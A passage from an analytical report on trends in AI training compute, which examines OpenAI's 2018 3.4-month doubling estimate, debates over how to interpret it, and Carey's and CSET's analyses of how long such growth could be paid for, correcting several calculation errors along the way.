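The two methods never differ by more than about 40%, well within the claimed accuracy of a factor of two to three. Some other estimates are much rougher, such as the one for Google's 2016 translation system. OpenAI started from a training run of nine days on 96 GPUs, or about 2.5 petaflop/s-days. Google's production version was trained on 100 to 1,000 times more data but made one pass through it instead of ten, so it would have needed 10 to 100 times the compute. OpenAI multiplied by 32, the geometric mean of 10 and 100, and got 79 petaflop/s-days, though the real figure could be anywhere from 25 to 250.

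OpenAI published its calculations for eleven of the fifteen models. The other four include AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which are at the end of the trend line and matter most for extrapolating it.

### Checking the headline figure

According to OpenAI, training compute grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. That is a little over 18 doublings, which would take about 62 months at 3.4 months each. AlexNet appeared in September 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, 61 months apart, so the growth between the two models matches the fitted doubling time. The 300,000-fold growth also implies that AlphaGo Zero took about 1,700 petaflop/s-days. A 3.4-month doubling time is about 11.5-fold growth a year, which OpenAI rounded to ten.

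OpenAI later changed its estimate from 3.5 months to 3.4. This looks like a rounding correction rather than a new estimate, because the chart's original caption, which AI Impacts preserved, already gives 3.43 months for the line of best fit. OpenAI's revised comparison with Moore's law gives a sevenfold increase, which would take 5.6 years at a doubling every two years. That is slightly longer than the gap between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, but the discrepancy is trivial compared with the 300,000-fold increase in training compute.

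Errors in the individual compute estimates cannot change the rate very much, and they are a less serious problem than the choice of models. If the estimate for AlexNet were three times too low and the estimate for AlphaGo Zero three times too high, compute would have doubled 15 times instead of 18, and the doubling time would be about 4.1 months. Opposite errors would shorten it to 2.9 months.

### Where the growth came from

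OpenAI divided the history of training compute into four eras. Before 2012, AI researchers seldom used GPUs, which made any of the results on the chart difficult to achieve. From 2012 to 2014, most researchers used one to eight GPUs, each with a peak speed of 1 to 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s, because few had the equipment and software to train on many chips at once. Their training runs used between 0.001 and 0.1 petaflop/s-days.

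From 2014 to 2016, the large runs used 10 to 100 GPUs, each capable of 5 to 10 trillion FLOP/s, and required 0.1 to 10 petaflop/s-days of compute. Developers divided the work through data parallelism, in which each chip processes a different share of the training examples and the chips then combine their results. Adding chips brought diminishing returns, so developers had little reason to train on a larger scale.

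In 2016 and 2017 several methods raised this limit, at least for some applications. Developers learned to train on much larger batches of examples. In architecture search, a program trains thousands of candidate networks to find a good design, and many chips can work on different candidates at once. In expert iteration, the method behind AlphaGo Zero, a program searches ahead for better moves than its network would choose and then trains the network on them. Google's TPUs and faster connections between chips also helped.

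Based on these ranges, compute per run rose roughly a hundredfold from 2012–2014 to 2014–2016. The number of chips rose about tenfold and the speed of each chip about fivefold. Longer training would explain the remaining factor of two.

OpenAI's figures for single models are even stronger evidence that the growth came mainly from using more chips. AlexNet was trained on two GPUs for 5.5 days, while Neural Architecture Search used 800 GPUs, each 2.7 times as fast, for 28 days. The number of chips rose 400-fold and the training time fivefold. Of the total growth of 3.7 orders of magnitude, more chips contributed 2.6, longer training 0.7, and faster chips 0.4, or about a ninth. Even this may overstate the gain per dollar, because AlexNet used gaming cards and Neural Architecture Search used professional cards, which cost several times as much. However, the comparison leaves out TPUs, which may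 have contributed more in 2017.

OpenAI also attributed the trend as a whole mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them, and only partly to hardware that performed more operations per second for a given price. A forecaster has less reason to extend this trend than a trend in hardware prices, since it depends on what a few organizations decide to spend. OpenAI acknowledged that cost would eventually limit the number of chips and that physics would limit the efficiency of each chip, but thought it would be a mistake to feel confident that growth would stop in the short term. Within two months, *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) examined how long developers could pay for this growth.

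### The years before 2012

In November 2019, four other OpenAI researchers extended the series back to 1959 by adding about ten older results, beginning with the perceptron, an early learning machine. OpenAI found that compute had doubled about every two years until 2012, close to the pace of Moore's law, and every 3.4 months afterwards. It warned that the older estimates were accurate only to within an order of magnitude, because computer designs varied widely and many papers omitted equipment details.

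The long period makes up for much of this imprecision. Compute that doubles every 24 months would double about 26 times between 1959 and 2012, growing by a factor of roughly 10^8. A tenfold error at one end would change the estimated doubling time to somewhere between 21 and 27 months. The slower rate before 2012 is therefore quite secure as an average over these models, though about ten models are too few to infer much about any single decade.

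Computing was getting cheaper at a similar or somewhat faster pace in those years. On Nordhaus's figures, the cost of a computation halved about every 1.6 years. If both trends are right, spending on a notable training run did not grow for half a century and may have fallen. OpenAI's explanation was that those methods could use only so much compute and people would pay only so much to scale up experiments. The rapid growth in spending after 2012 therefore had no long precedent for forecasters to extend.

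The series also showed little effect from the "AI winters", periods when interest in AI and funding for it collapsed. But it covers only systems that learn from data, so it omits expert systems, which relied on rules written by people and attracted substantial investment in this era.

### What fifteen chosen models can bear

Selecting models that used a lot of compute suits a claim about the largest training runs, but it makes the series useless as a guide to ordinary research. The chart also includes DQN, a 2013 DeepMind program that learned to play Atari video games, which was not among the largest runs. OpenAI calculated that training DQN took 0.000027 petaflop/s-days, about 1/200 of what AlexNet had taken the year before. This low, early point makes the fitted line steeper. Whether DQN used a lot of compute "for its time" depends on whether one compares it with image recognition models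 or with other programs that learned games.

Growth was also far from steady. Deep Speech 2, which appeared in December 2015, used more compute than any earlier model for which OpenAI published a calculation. It used about 50 times as much as AlexNet, which implies a doubling roughly every seven months. Compute then rose almost 6,000-fold in the 22 months to AlphaGo Zero, doubling in less than two months on average. The 3.4-month rate averages these two very different phases. The acceleration fits OpenAI's account of 2016, when new methods made it worthwhile to use many more chips, but such a change could easily be a one-time increase. Developers who have just gone from using ten chips to a thousand will not necessarily manage another hundredfold increase two years later.

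The estimated doubling time changes little without AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, even though AlphaGo Zero used about 20 times as much compute as the largest earlier model with a published calculation. From AlexNet to Google's translation system, training compute rose about 14,000-fold in four years, doubling every 3.5 months. The doubling time would be 4.0 months if the translation system used 25 petaflop/s-days, and 3.1 months if it used 250.

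The Go programs distort the trend more when someone extrapolates it, because they set a very high starting point. They also had an unusual advantage: a program that plays against itself can generate as many training examples as its developers can pay for, whereas a translation system needs text written by people. Lyzhov (2021) estimated in *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* that training compute doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021.

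The sample also mixes different kinds of training run. For Neural Architecture Search, OpenAI added up the training of 12,800 candidate networks, each of which took about 0.0017 petaflop/s-days, less than AlexNet. This is defensible because the search was the project's reported result. But researchers on the other projects also trained trial versions to find good settings, and OpenAI left those out. If OpenAI had counted only the final network for each project, Neural Architecture Search would have been one of the small models on the chart. The requirement for published details also excludes runs that companies did not disclose. OpenAI thought that runs as large as AlphaGo Zero's might already be happening in commercial products.

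In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues fitted a trend to 31 models from the same period and got a doubling time of 3.7 months, with a 95% range of 2.8 to 6.2 months. OpenAI's figure was therefore a fair summary of those years, but it had a wide margin of error that its chart did not show.

OpenAI excluded a number of important results that used little compute and listed them in an appendix. The most striking is the Transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in June 2017 and later language models adopted. OpenAI put its training at 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about one 19,000th of what AlphaGo Zero took a few months later. Generative adversarial networks, which produce realistic images by setting two networks against each other, took less than 0.006 petaflop/s-days. Adam, which became a standard method for adjusting a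 network's weights, took less than 0.0007. These omissions do not bias an estimate of how fast the largest runs grew, but they weaken the inference from growth in compute to progress in AI, because some of the most useful advances of the period required very little compute.

A new method can also reduce the compute needed to match an old result. *AI and efficiency*, OpenAI's follow-up to the 2018 analysis, estimated that AlphaZero reached AlphaGo Zero's level with eight times less compute one year later. It also found that the Transformer surpassed Seq2Seq at translating English into French with 61 times less. The 2018 analysis put both the Transformer and Seq2Seq near 0.09 petaflop/s-days, so the two analyses must have counted different training runs. The choice of run can evidently change an estimate by much more than the stated error of a factor of two to three.

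The estimate received little independent scrutiny at the time. AI Impacts posted it on its website on 17 May 2018, the day after OpenAI published it, but did not make a separate measurement. AI Impacts summarized the estimate as an apparent doubling every 3.5 months and said that it had not verified the calculations or looked for other reports on the subject. OpenAI had also thanked Katja Grace, the co-founder of AI Impacts, for help with the analysis.

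### Garfinkel's pessimistic reading

OpenAI presented the trend as a reason to prepare for AI systems far more capable than those of 2018. Greg Brockman, its chief technology officer, used it to argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might plausibly arrive soon. In December 2018, AI Impacts published *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, a reply by Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Garfinkel accepted the measurement but thought people could just as easily read it as bad news about progress.

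People already had some idea of how much AI had improved. He argued that if compute had grown much faster than they realized, each increase had achieved less than they thought. They would also have overestimated how long the growth could last, because spending that rises quickly reaches a limit sooner. If compute was one of the main causes of progress, as OpenAI supposed, progress would slow fairly soon, and AI would be less advanced at that point than people had hoped.

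To illustrate the first step, suppose that scores on a hypothetical test rose by 22 points between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, entirely because of increased compute. Someone who believed that compute had grown sevenfold, in line with Moore's law, would conclude that each tenfold increase added about 26 points. If compute instead grew 300,000-fold, each tenfold increase added only about four points. If compute growth then slows to the pace of Moore's law, scores will rise by about 0.6 points a year, down from more than four.

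Garfinkel considered this roughly the default conclusion, because people usually draw it in other fields. Drug companies have spent exponentially more on research without finding new drugs any faster. This pattern is known as Eroom's law (Moore spelled backwards), and the industry treats it as a cause for concern. Economists have described similar patterns in agriculture and semiconductors. Garfinkel allowed that AI might be different, but wanted people who thought so to give clear reasons.

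He also pointed out that the data describe only the best-funded projects, so they imply little about the future if progress depends on how much compute a typical talented researcher has rather than on what the single richest team can do.

### The opposing reading and the replies

The author of *On AI and Compute*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2019, first took OpenAI's finding as a sign that powerful AI was closer, and still disagreed with Garfinkel after considering his argument. The post sets out the disagreement as a simple equation:

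capability = compute × algorithms

If training compute turns out to be higher than expected, estimates of either algorithms or capability have to change. Garfinkel takes capability as known and concludes that algorithms are worse than people thought. The post argues that capability might instead be higher than observers believed, because they measure it so imprecisely. It concedes that Garfinkel's adjustment is probably the right default, with some room for the other.

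A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *On AI and Compute* asked what it meant to revise algorithms downward. The commenter noted that observing how capability changes with compute does not reveal how good algorithms are now, and suggested that the author may have meant their rate of improvement. This objection is correct, and it improves Garfinkel's case, which then does not require an estimate of how good algorithms are in absolute terms. The growth rate of capability is the sum of the growth rates of compute and algorithms, just as the growth rate of compute is the sum of those of spending and price-performance. If the growth rate of capability is known, attributing more of it to compute leaves less for algorithms, so progress will slow more once compute stops growing.

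The post's author also argued that AI might surpass the computing power of the human brain before spending reached its limit. Based on the number of neurons in the cortex, he placed AlphaZero's compute at about the level of a blackbird's, so advances closer to the human level could be much more impressive than those so far. One reader thought the comparison supported Garfinkel. The reader argued that a blackbird copes with the real world without practising over millions of games, and appears to solve some problems by common sense, so a system with a blackbird's compute and such narrow abilities must have poor algorithms. The author replied that training is more like evolution than like the life of one bird, and that evolution also needed an enormous number of attempts.

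Another participant asked whether the author would agree with Garfinkel if people knew what level of capability corresponded to human-level AI and could watch research approach it. The author said yes, provided that they had already known the rate of approach before OpenAI published its data. The participant said he forecast roughly this way himself, from his impressions of progress, and trusted such forecasts more than those based on compute alone. He concluded that the OpenAI data should push predicted dates later for people who forecast this way without knowing how fast compute was growing. The same data can lead to earlier dates if a forecast starts from a required amount of compute.

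Other replies concerned the measurement. One critic of FLOPS as a unit compared a computer that runs at 100 million operations per second with a thousand computers that run at one million each. The thousand have ten times the total speed, but on many problems they will always be slower because they have to wait for data from one another. This is a fair objection to adding up the peak speeds of chips, but it has less force against OpenAI's count, which is meant to measure the operations a training run actually performed. It does affect the estimates based on GPU time, because OpenAI assumed 33% utilization whether a run used two GPUs or 800. The direct count for Neural Architecture Search implies utilization of about 23%.

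The same critic called the training time of the final program misleading, because developers rerun and test such systems over and over before they work. He preferred to count all the engineering time. The author replied that training time measures how quickly a finished system can overtake people, while engineering time measures how large the project was. The critic's point matters for a forecast of cost, because a developer also has to pay for the failed runs.

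Several readers thought hardware prices might fall faster than before as demand for AI chips grew. One suggested that manufacturers would build more factories to supply buyers willing to pay for huge numbers of processors, and that costs would fall as cumulative production grew. Another said that demand leads to cheaper hardware after a delay, because specialized chips take time to develop and test. If they were right, the slow GPU price trend that AI Impacts had measured up to 2017 would understate later gains, and compute growth would not have to slow all the way to that trend's rate when spending levelled off.

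Garfinkel had anticipated the threshold argument in a note. Someone making it would have to use evidence such as the human brain to estimate how much compute human-level abilities require, predict that this amount would become available before the trend ended, and show that little else would be needed to train such a system quickly. OpenAI's data would then bring the expected date of such a system forward, perhaps from ten years away to five. He thought it very difficult to make all three parts convincing at once. Cotra's biological anchors report, which appeared less than two years later, was a much more elaborate attempt at such an argument.

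## How long the 3.4-month doubling could be paid for, and what it would reach

Less than two months after OpenAI published its analysis, Ryan Carey, like Garfinkel a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, combined its growth rate with AI Impacts' price trends. He worked out how fast the cost of the largest AI experiment was rising and how soon it would reach the most a company or government could plausibly pay. He concluded that this growth in compute could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years. He also estimated how much compute the largest experiment would use by then and compared this with the compute needed to simulate a human brain.

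### Carey's starting cost and ceilings

Carey used OpenAI's original doubling time of 3.5 months. He assumed that compute gets ten times cheaper every 4 to 12 years, taking the lower figure from AI Impacts' long-run trend and the upper from its Passmark trend.

Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including the experiments before the final run. He supported this with two rough estimates, whose ranges meet at that figure. The first started from a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, that the hardware cost as much as $35 million. Carey allowed for DeepMind's use of the hardware on other projects and for costs such as electricity, and got $10–30 million. The second started from Google's public price of $6.50 an hour for a TPU, at which the final run alone would have cost $35 million. Carey guessed that Google's own costs were a tenth of that, which gives about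 $3 million for the final run and $3–10 million for the whole project.

The rental estimate looks high. At $6.50 an hour for 180 teraFLOPS, one petaflop/s-day costs about $870 at peak speed, or $2,600 at one-third utilization. Carey put AlphaGo Zero at 1,860 petaflop/s-days. At one-third utilization, that much compute would cost about $4.8 million to rent and perhaps $0.5 million for Google to provide. DeepMind may have used less efficient chips for part of the work, but the final run could easily have cost Google $1 million or less.

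Carey set the ceiling for a company at $20 billion, because Amazon and Google had research and development budgets of $22.6 billion and $16.6 billion. A company at this ceiling would spend roughly its entire research budget on one experiment. For the US government, he chose $200 billion, or 1% of GDP. He described the resulting dates as upper bounds, since the trend could stop sooner if AI research proved less useful than investors expected.

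### Correcting the growth in cost

The growth in cost is the growth in compute minus the growth in compute per dollar, here in orders of magnitude per year:

- A doubling every 3.5 months is a factor of ten every 0.969 years, or 1 ÷ 0.969 = 1.032 orders of magnitude per year.
- Prices that fall tenfold in 12 years contribute 1 ÷ 12 = 0.083 per year. Prices that fall tenfold in four years contribute 0.25.
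- Cost therefore grows by 1.032 − 0.083 = 0.949 orders of magnitude per year, or tenfold every 1.05 years, if prices fall slowly.
- If prices fall quickly, it grows by 1.032 − 0.25 = 0.782, or tenfold every 1.28 years.

Carey got 1.13 and 1.39 years instead. In his footnote for the slow price trend, he computes 12 ÷ (12 × 0.969 − 1), which equals 1 ÷ (0.969 − 1/12). This subtracts a rate (1/12, in factors of ten per year) from a duration (0.969, in years per factor of ten). He should have converted the duration to a rate first.

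The mistake had little effect because 0.969 is close to its own reciprocal. With a slower trend, it would have been obvious. If compute doubled every six months, it would grow tenfold in 1.66 years. Carey's formula would then give 0.63 years for cost to grow tenfold, instead of the correct 1.93 years. That would mean cost was growing much faster than compute even though prices were falling.

The trend can last as long as the cost takes to rise from $10 million to the ceiling, which is the number of tenfold increases between them multiplied by the time each increase takes.

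| Ceiling on one experiment | Factors of ten above $10 million | Carey's figures (years) | Corrected (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion, a company | 3.30 | 3.7–4.6 | 3.5–4.2 |
| $200 billion, a government | 4.30 | 4.9–6.0 | 4.5–5.5 |
| $200 billion, with hardware a further 1,000 times cheaper | 7.30 | 8.2–10.2 | 7.7–9.3 |

Carey rounded his results to 3.5–4.5 years for a company and 5–6 years for a government. The last row shows what happens if specialized chips make compute 1,000 times cheaper on top of the usual price decline, which has the same effect as raising the ceiling 1,000-fold. He thought the 3.4-month doubling could continue much longer than a decade only if the economy grew tenfold or more every year.

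The correction slightly strengthens Carey's conclusion, since every limit now comes sooner. The starting date matters more. Carey seems to have counted from the time of writing, nine months after AlphaGo Zero. If we count from AlphaGo Zero, in October 2017, the company limit falls between spring 2021 and the start of 2022.

How long the growth could be paid for depends most on its rate. In *Projecting compute trends*, Epoch AI accepts Carey's point that such growth cannot outrun the economy for many years, and gives a doubling time of six months for the deep learning era. With that rate and Carey's other inputs, a company could have paid for this growth for 6 to 9 years and a government for 8 to 12.

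### The Manhattan Project and Apollo as precedents

Carey justified the 1% ceiling by saying that the United States had spent 1% of annual GDP on the Manhattan Project and about 0.5% on NASA during the Apollo program. The Manhattan Project figure is too high because the passage he quoted for it compares the project's cost over three years, $2 billion, with GDP in 1945 alone. Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a study for the US Congress, compared each program's most expensive year with that year's GDP and got 0.4% for both. Carey's NASA figure covers the whole agency. Stine found that Apollo received $3.0 billion of the agency's $4.5 billion in 1966.

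*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get* (Berg and Ho, 2025) also puts the Manhattan Project's peak spending at 0.4% of GDP, equivalent to about $122 billion in 2025, and NASA's at around 0.8%, or $244 billion. The NASA share is higher than the 0.55% implied by the budget and GDP figures that Carey cited.

If the precedent is 0.4% of GDP, Carey's government ceiling drops from $200 billion to $80 billion, and the corrected limit moves from 4.5–5.5 years to 4.1–5.0. Carey's source also put spending on nuclear weapons around 1950 much higher, at about 4.5% of GDP, though that figure comes from multiplying their average share of the defence budget over six years by the budget in the last of those years. Raising the ceiling from 1% to 4.5% would add only eight to ten months. With costs growing almost tenfold a year, the exact share of GDP hardly affects when the trend ends. It matters more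 in a forecast like Cotra's, which also caps spending at 1% of GDP but has spending grow much more slowly.

Giving spending as a share of GDP also doesn't specify whether the money buys the chips outright or covers only one training run's share of their cost. Berg and Ho imagined a government that invests $244 billion a year for three years, spends four-fifths of it on chips, and then trains one model for 100 days. They estimated that the run would use about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. If the chips last four years, a 100-day run uses up about 7% of their life, so a run whose share of the hardware cost was $200 billion would require almost $3 trillion of chips.

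Carey's $10 million mixes an estimate that starts from the purchase price of the machines with one that starts from the price of renting them. If purchase costs are used at both ends, going from $35 million to $200 billion takes 4.0 to 4.8 years at the corrected rates. This is close enough to his answer that mixing them does not undermine it.

### Brockman's five more years

On 26 June 2018, two weeks before Carey's post, Greg Brockman of OpenAI testified at a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives. He said OpenAI expected the 3.5-month doubling to continue for the next five years with proven hardware technologies, without breakthroughs such as quantum computing. He illustrated this with a phone battery whose life grows from 800 years to 100 million years over those five years. That is a 125,000-fold increase, close to the 145,000-fold increase that a 3.5-month doubling gives over five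 years, so he evidently meant that growth would continue at the full rate.

He was more careful in his written statement, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*. He expected the trend to continue but gave no end date, saying only that the existing approach to computing allowed "substantial increases in compute each year for at least the next five years". As evidence, he mentioned more than 45 hardware startups that OpenAI was tracking.

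Carey called the five-year prediction bold. On his figures, private organizations would have fallen behind the trend by then, and a government could have kept up for at most another year. At the corrected rates, the cost of the largest experiment would rise from $10 million to about $80 billion in five years if compute prices fell tenfold every four years, and to $550 billion if a tenfold fall took 12 years. To keep the cost within $20 billion, the startups and their competitors would have had to make compute about 70 times cheaper in five years, which means a tenfold fall in price every 2.7 years. AI Impacts had found nothing close to that rate in recent GPU prices.

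Brockman's prediction is more plausible if AlphaGo Zero cost less to train. OpenAI estimated that the hardware cost single-digit millions of dollars, so one run might have cost only $1 million. That starting cost would lower every figure by a factor of ten, putting the 2023 experiment at $8–55 billion. The richest companies could have afforded that if prices fell quickly. Much of the disagreement between Carey and Brockman therefore depends on the cost of AlphaGo Zero, which neither knew precisely.

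OpenAI also argued that companies could find the chips they needed. In 2018 companies used most of their neural network hardware to run finished models rather than to train new ones, so they could divert some of it to training, or justify buying larger fleets for both purposes. OpenAI thought the trend could continue for several more years with enough economic incentive. It added that the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, so absolute limits were still far away. But going from $5 million to $1 trillion, an increase of 5.3 factors of ten, would take only 5.6 to 6.8 years at the corrected rates.

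### A simulated childhood and other milestones

Carey then estimated how much compute the largest experiment would use when the trend became unaffordable. At the earliest limit, 3.7 years on his figures, it would use 1.3 × 10^7 petaflop/s-days. At the latest limit, which assumes government funding and much cheaper chips, it would use 5.6 × 10^13. The corrected rates reduce these estimates to 7.3 × 10^6 and about 8 × 10^12. Carey compared his range with three milestones that might matter for AGI.

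One milestone was the compute needed to simulate a human brain from birth to the age of 18. AI Impacts had collected estimates of the speed that such a simulation requires, with a median of 10^18 FLOP/s. Eighteen years is 6,570 days, so the total is:

10^18 FLOP/s × 6,570 days = 6.57 × 10^6 petaflop/s-days ≈ 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP

The median estimate is about 3,500 times the compute AlphaGo Zero used, and the trend would reach it in 3.4 years. Carey could therefore say that an experiment would pass the estimate before a company ran out of money. With the corrected rates the margin is very thin, because a company would reach its spending limit after 3.5 years if prices fall slowly.

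Carey also made an error in explaining the median. He matched 10^18 FLOP/s to a simulation with Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, which model the electrical activity of nerve cells in detail, and said that the figure was 10^11 neurons multiplied by 1.2 million operations per second each. That product is 1.2 × 10^17. With this lower figure, the trend would reach the milestone about 11 months sooner.

Such an error is small compared with the disagreement among the estimates. Moravec's estimate of 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s implies about 200 petaflop/s-days for a childhood, and training AlphaGo Zero had already taken nine times that. The highest estimate, for a simulation that includes the brain's small molecules, is 10^25 FLOP/s, which implies 6.6 × 10^13 petaflop/s-days. Carey's most generous projection fell just short of this total, and the corrected projection is one-eighth of it.

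If Moravec's estimate was right, DeepMind used nine times the compute of a human childhood to train a program that could only play Go. This would not contradict Carey's milestone, because he said the AI would also need an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a person does, and built-in knowledge and data similar to a person's. Compute was the only one of these requirements that he could project.

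Carey's second milestone allowed for an AI that learns more slowly than a child. AlphaGo Zero became superhuman after about 2.5 million games, which would take 285 years at an hour each. Simulating a brain for that long takes about 10^8 petaflop/s-days, 16 times as much compute as simulating a childhood, and the trend would take another 14 months to reach it. No company could pay for this under Carey's spending ceiling. A government could if compute prices fell quickly, but not quite if they fell slowly.

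The last milestone was simulating the whole evolution of nervous systems. Carey took the method from Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, who considered 10^25 neurons over a billion years. At 1 to 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, this comes to 4 × 10^21 to 4 × 10^31 petaflop/s-days. Even the low end is almost nine orders of magnitude beyond the corrected projection with government money and cheap chips. If only falling prices drove growth from then on, closing that gap would take another 35 to 100 years.

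Carey guessed that AGI would be easier than the evolution milestone, because people would supply most of the learning algorithm and a computer wouldn't have to discover it by trial and error. He was unsure whether it would be easier than the milestone based on Go games. General intelligence probably requires more examples than one board game. But the original AlphaGo started from human games and needed about a tenth as many as AlphaGo Zero, and a brain simulation may waste much of its compute on detail irrelevant to thinking.

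He also offered a rougher test that doesn't involve comparisons with brains. Anyone who thinks AGI is further from AlphaGo Zero than AlphaGo Zero was from AlexNet should expect it to be more than six years away. Under the spending ceilings, no company could afford to repeat the 300,000-fold increase in compute from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, because $20 billion would buy only 3,900 to 23,000 times AlphaGo Zero's compute by the time the trend reached that cost. A government's $200 billion would buy 48,000 to 470,000 times AlphaGo Zero's compute.

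Those ranges come entirely from the price trend. If prices fall faster, the government reaches its spending ceiling only one year later, but it can buy ten times as much compute by then. Carey's uncertainty about prices therefore had little effect on his answer about dates, but it mattered a lot for which milestones would be reached.

### The affordability question again in 2022

Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, repeated the exercise with newer prices. Their 2022 study, *AI and Compute: How Much Longer Can Computing Power Drive Artificial Intelligence Progress?*, extends OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling into the 2020s. They began with the simplifying assumptions that the price of compute stays constant and that developers can get as many chips as they will pay for.

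Lohn and Musser priced compute at about $450 per petaflop/s-day, the cost of renting one of Google's third-generation TPUs for 57 hours and running it at its advertised maximum speed. Real runs reach at most 30–50% of that speed, so the true cost would be two to three times as high. They chose the low price to avoid exaggerating the problem. At this price, training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would have cost $1.65 million, though they thought $4.6 million was more realistic.

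By the end of 2021, the trend line called for a model of just over a million petaflop/s-days, at a cost of over $450 million. From there the projected cost passes several landmarks in quick succession:

| Landmark | Cost | Date the trend line reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| Search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
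| Apollo program, one year | $450 billion | October 2024 |
| US GDP | all of it | June 2026 |

The Apollo entry is wrong. Lohn and Musser took 2.2% of GDP from Stine's study, but Stine gave 2.2% as Apollo's share of federal spending. At the correct 0.4% of GDP, the program would cost around $80 billion a year, and the trend line would reach that cost in February 2024. Lohn and Musser expected the trend to break within two or three years at the latest, and thought it might have broken already.

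Their own numbers suggest that growth had slowed. They wrote that the 3.4-month doubling had continued more or less uninterrupted from AlexNet to GPT-3, but also that GPT-3 used 600,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. That increase took almost eight years, which implies a doubling time of 4.8 months. If compute had doubled every 3.4 months over that period, it would have grown more than 100-million-fold. GPT-3 used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had two and a half years earlier.

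Lohn and Musser noticed that GPT-3, at about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, was below the 20,000 on their trend line. But the line was already low. Extended back at the same rate, it gives only about 30 petaflop/s-days in October 2017, a sixtieth of what AlphaGo Zero used. If they had started the line at AlphaGo Zero, as Carey did, every date in the table would be about 20 months earlier, and GPT-3 would be below the line by a factor of about 300.

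#### What constant prices change

Lohn and Musser then consider falling prices. If compute per dollar doubles every four years, the trend line reaches US GDP in November 2026 instead of June, and if it doubles every two years, in May 2027. Even a doubling every year would only delay it to the end of the decade. The assumption of constant prices therefore makes little difference to the study's main result, although it looks like the most pessimistic part of the study. Demand that doubles every 3.4 months grows much faster than compute per dollar plausibly could.

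Lohn and Musser also had some evidence for constant prices. The lowest price per gigaFLOPS listed on Wikipedia had not fallen since 2017, and Amazon and Google had not cut their prices for most of their GPUs. Nvidia's A100 chip, released in 2020, offered only 5% more single-precision FLOPS per rental dollar than the V100 from 2017. They quoted a range of speeds for the V100, so the gain could be anything from almost nothing to 17%.

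Most of this evidence is a weak measure of what AI developers paid. An unchanged price for an old chip shows little if customers can rent a better one. As Lohn and Musser pointed out, single-precision figures also miss the main improvement of those years, which was that Nvidia had made its newest chips two to three times faster at training by using fewer bits per number. Google's public TPU prices fell as well, from $870 per petaflop/s-day in February 2018 to $450 by the end of 2021. This halving in just under four years matches Lohn and Musser's middle assumption.

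Falling prices extend a compute trend by more when compute grows more slowly. If compute doubles every six months and compute per dollar doubles every two years, a given budget lasts a third longer than it would at constant prices. Under the 3.4-month trend, it lasts about a sixth longer. Once developers reach their spending limit, the largest training run stops growing if prices are constant, but still grows almost sixfold in a decade if compute per dollar doubles every four years.

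Lohn and Musser also doubted that developers could get enough chips at any price. From Nvidia's sales, they estimated that about 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year, which is probably an overestimate. By the end of 2025, training a single model on the trend line would require every one of these chips for three years. Ten times as many chips would delay this point by only a year. But in this projection, cost becomes a limit before chip supply does. The trend line passes Carey's $200 billion in mid-2024, and at $450 per petaflop/s-day, the model at the end of 2025 would cost over $8 trillion.

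## The 2020 GPU price study, and the step from peak speed to compute delivered

In March 2020, four months before the date on Cotra's draft, AI Impacts published a new study of GPU prices with data up to January of that year. Asya Bergal, its primary author, found that the price of peak speed was falling tenfold roughly every 17 years for single-precision arithmetic, every 10 years for half precision, and every 5 years for half-precision fused multiply-adds, an operation that neural networks use constantly. Over 20 years, these rates would make computing about 15, 100 or 10,000 times cheaper.

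All three rates are based on peak speed. The amount of computation a developer can buy also depends on utilization, how long the chip is in service, and costs beyond the chip. In this report, price per FLOPS means purchase price divided by peak speed, and FLOP per dollar means computation delivered per dollar spent.

### How AI Impacts measured the trends

AI Impacts built two series. For the first, it collected launch prices and peak speeds from Wikipedia, the hardware database TechPowerUp and other lists, converted the prices to 2019 dollars, and tracked the lowest price per FLOPS over time. The lowest single-precision price was $0.03 per gigaFLOPS, in 2017. AI Impacts offered $20 to anyone in a Facebook group of about 750 people who could find a cheaper card, and nobody had claimed the money after two months. This gives some reassurance about the end of the trend, but not about its earlier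 points.

The other series uses the prices retailers later charged for the cards. Passmark had recorded 38,138 prices for 352 GPUs between 2011 and early 2020, apparently from Amazon, Newegg and eBay. In its 2017 work, AI Impacts had also used Passmark's speed scores, though AI Impacts did not fully understand them. For the 2020 study, it took only the prices from Passmark and combined them with peak speeds from TechPowerUp.

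Some cards appeared briefly at very low prices because a seller had one or two left. Such offers are no use to a developer who needs thousands of chips. AI Impacts therefore removed the cheapest 5% of the data in each ten-day period, or each 30-day period for half precision, where it had less data. It then took the cheapest remaining card in each period and fitted an exponential trend.

| Peak speed measured in | Years per factor of ten, launch prices | Years per factor of ten, later selling prices | 95% interval for selling prices | Yearly fall in selling prices |
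|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single precision | 12.5 | 17 | 16.3–18.1 | 13% |
| Half precision | 8 | 10 | 8.8–11 | 21% |
| Half-precision fused multiply-add | 4 | 4.5 | 4–5.2 | 40% |

The single-precision series begin in 2007 for launch prices and 2011 for selling prices, and the half-precision series begin in 2014 and 2015, respectively. AI Impacts preferred the selling prices because launch prices miss the discounts on older cards. Its headline result rounded the time for a tenfold fall in the price of computing from 4.5 years up to 5. Over 20 years, this changes the total fall from a factor of about 28,000 to a factor of 10,000.

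### How far to trust the 17-year figure

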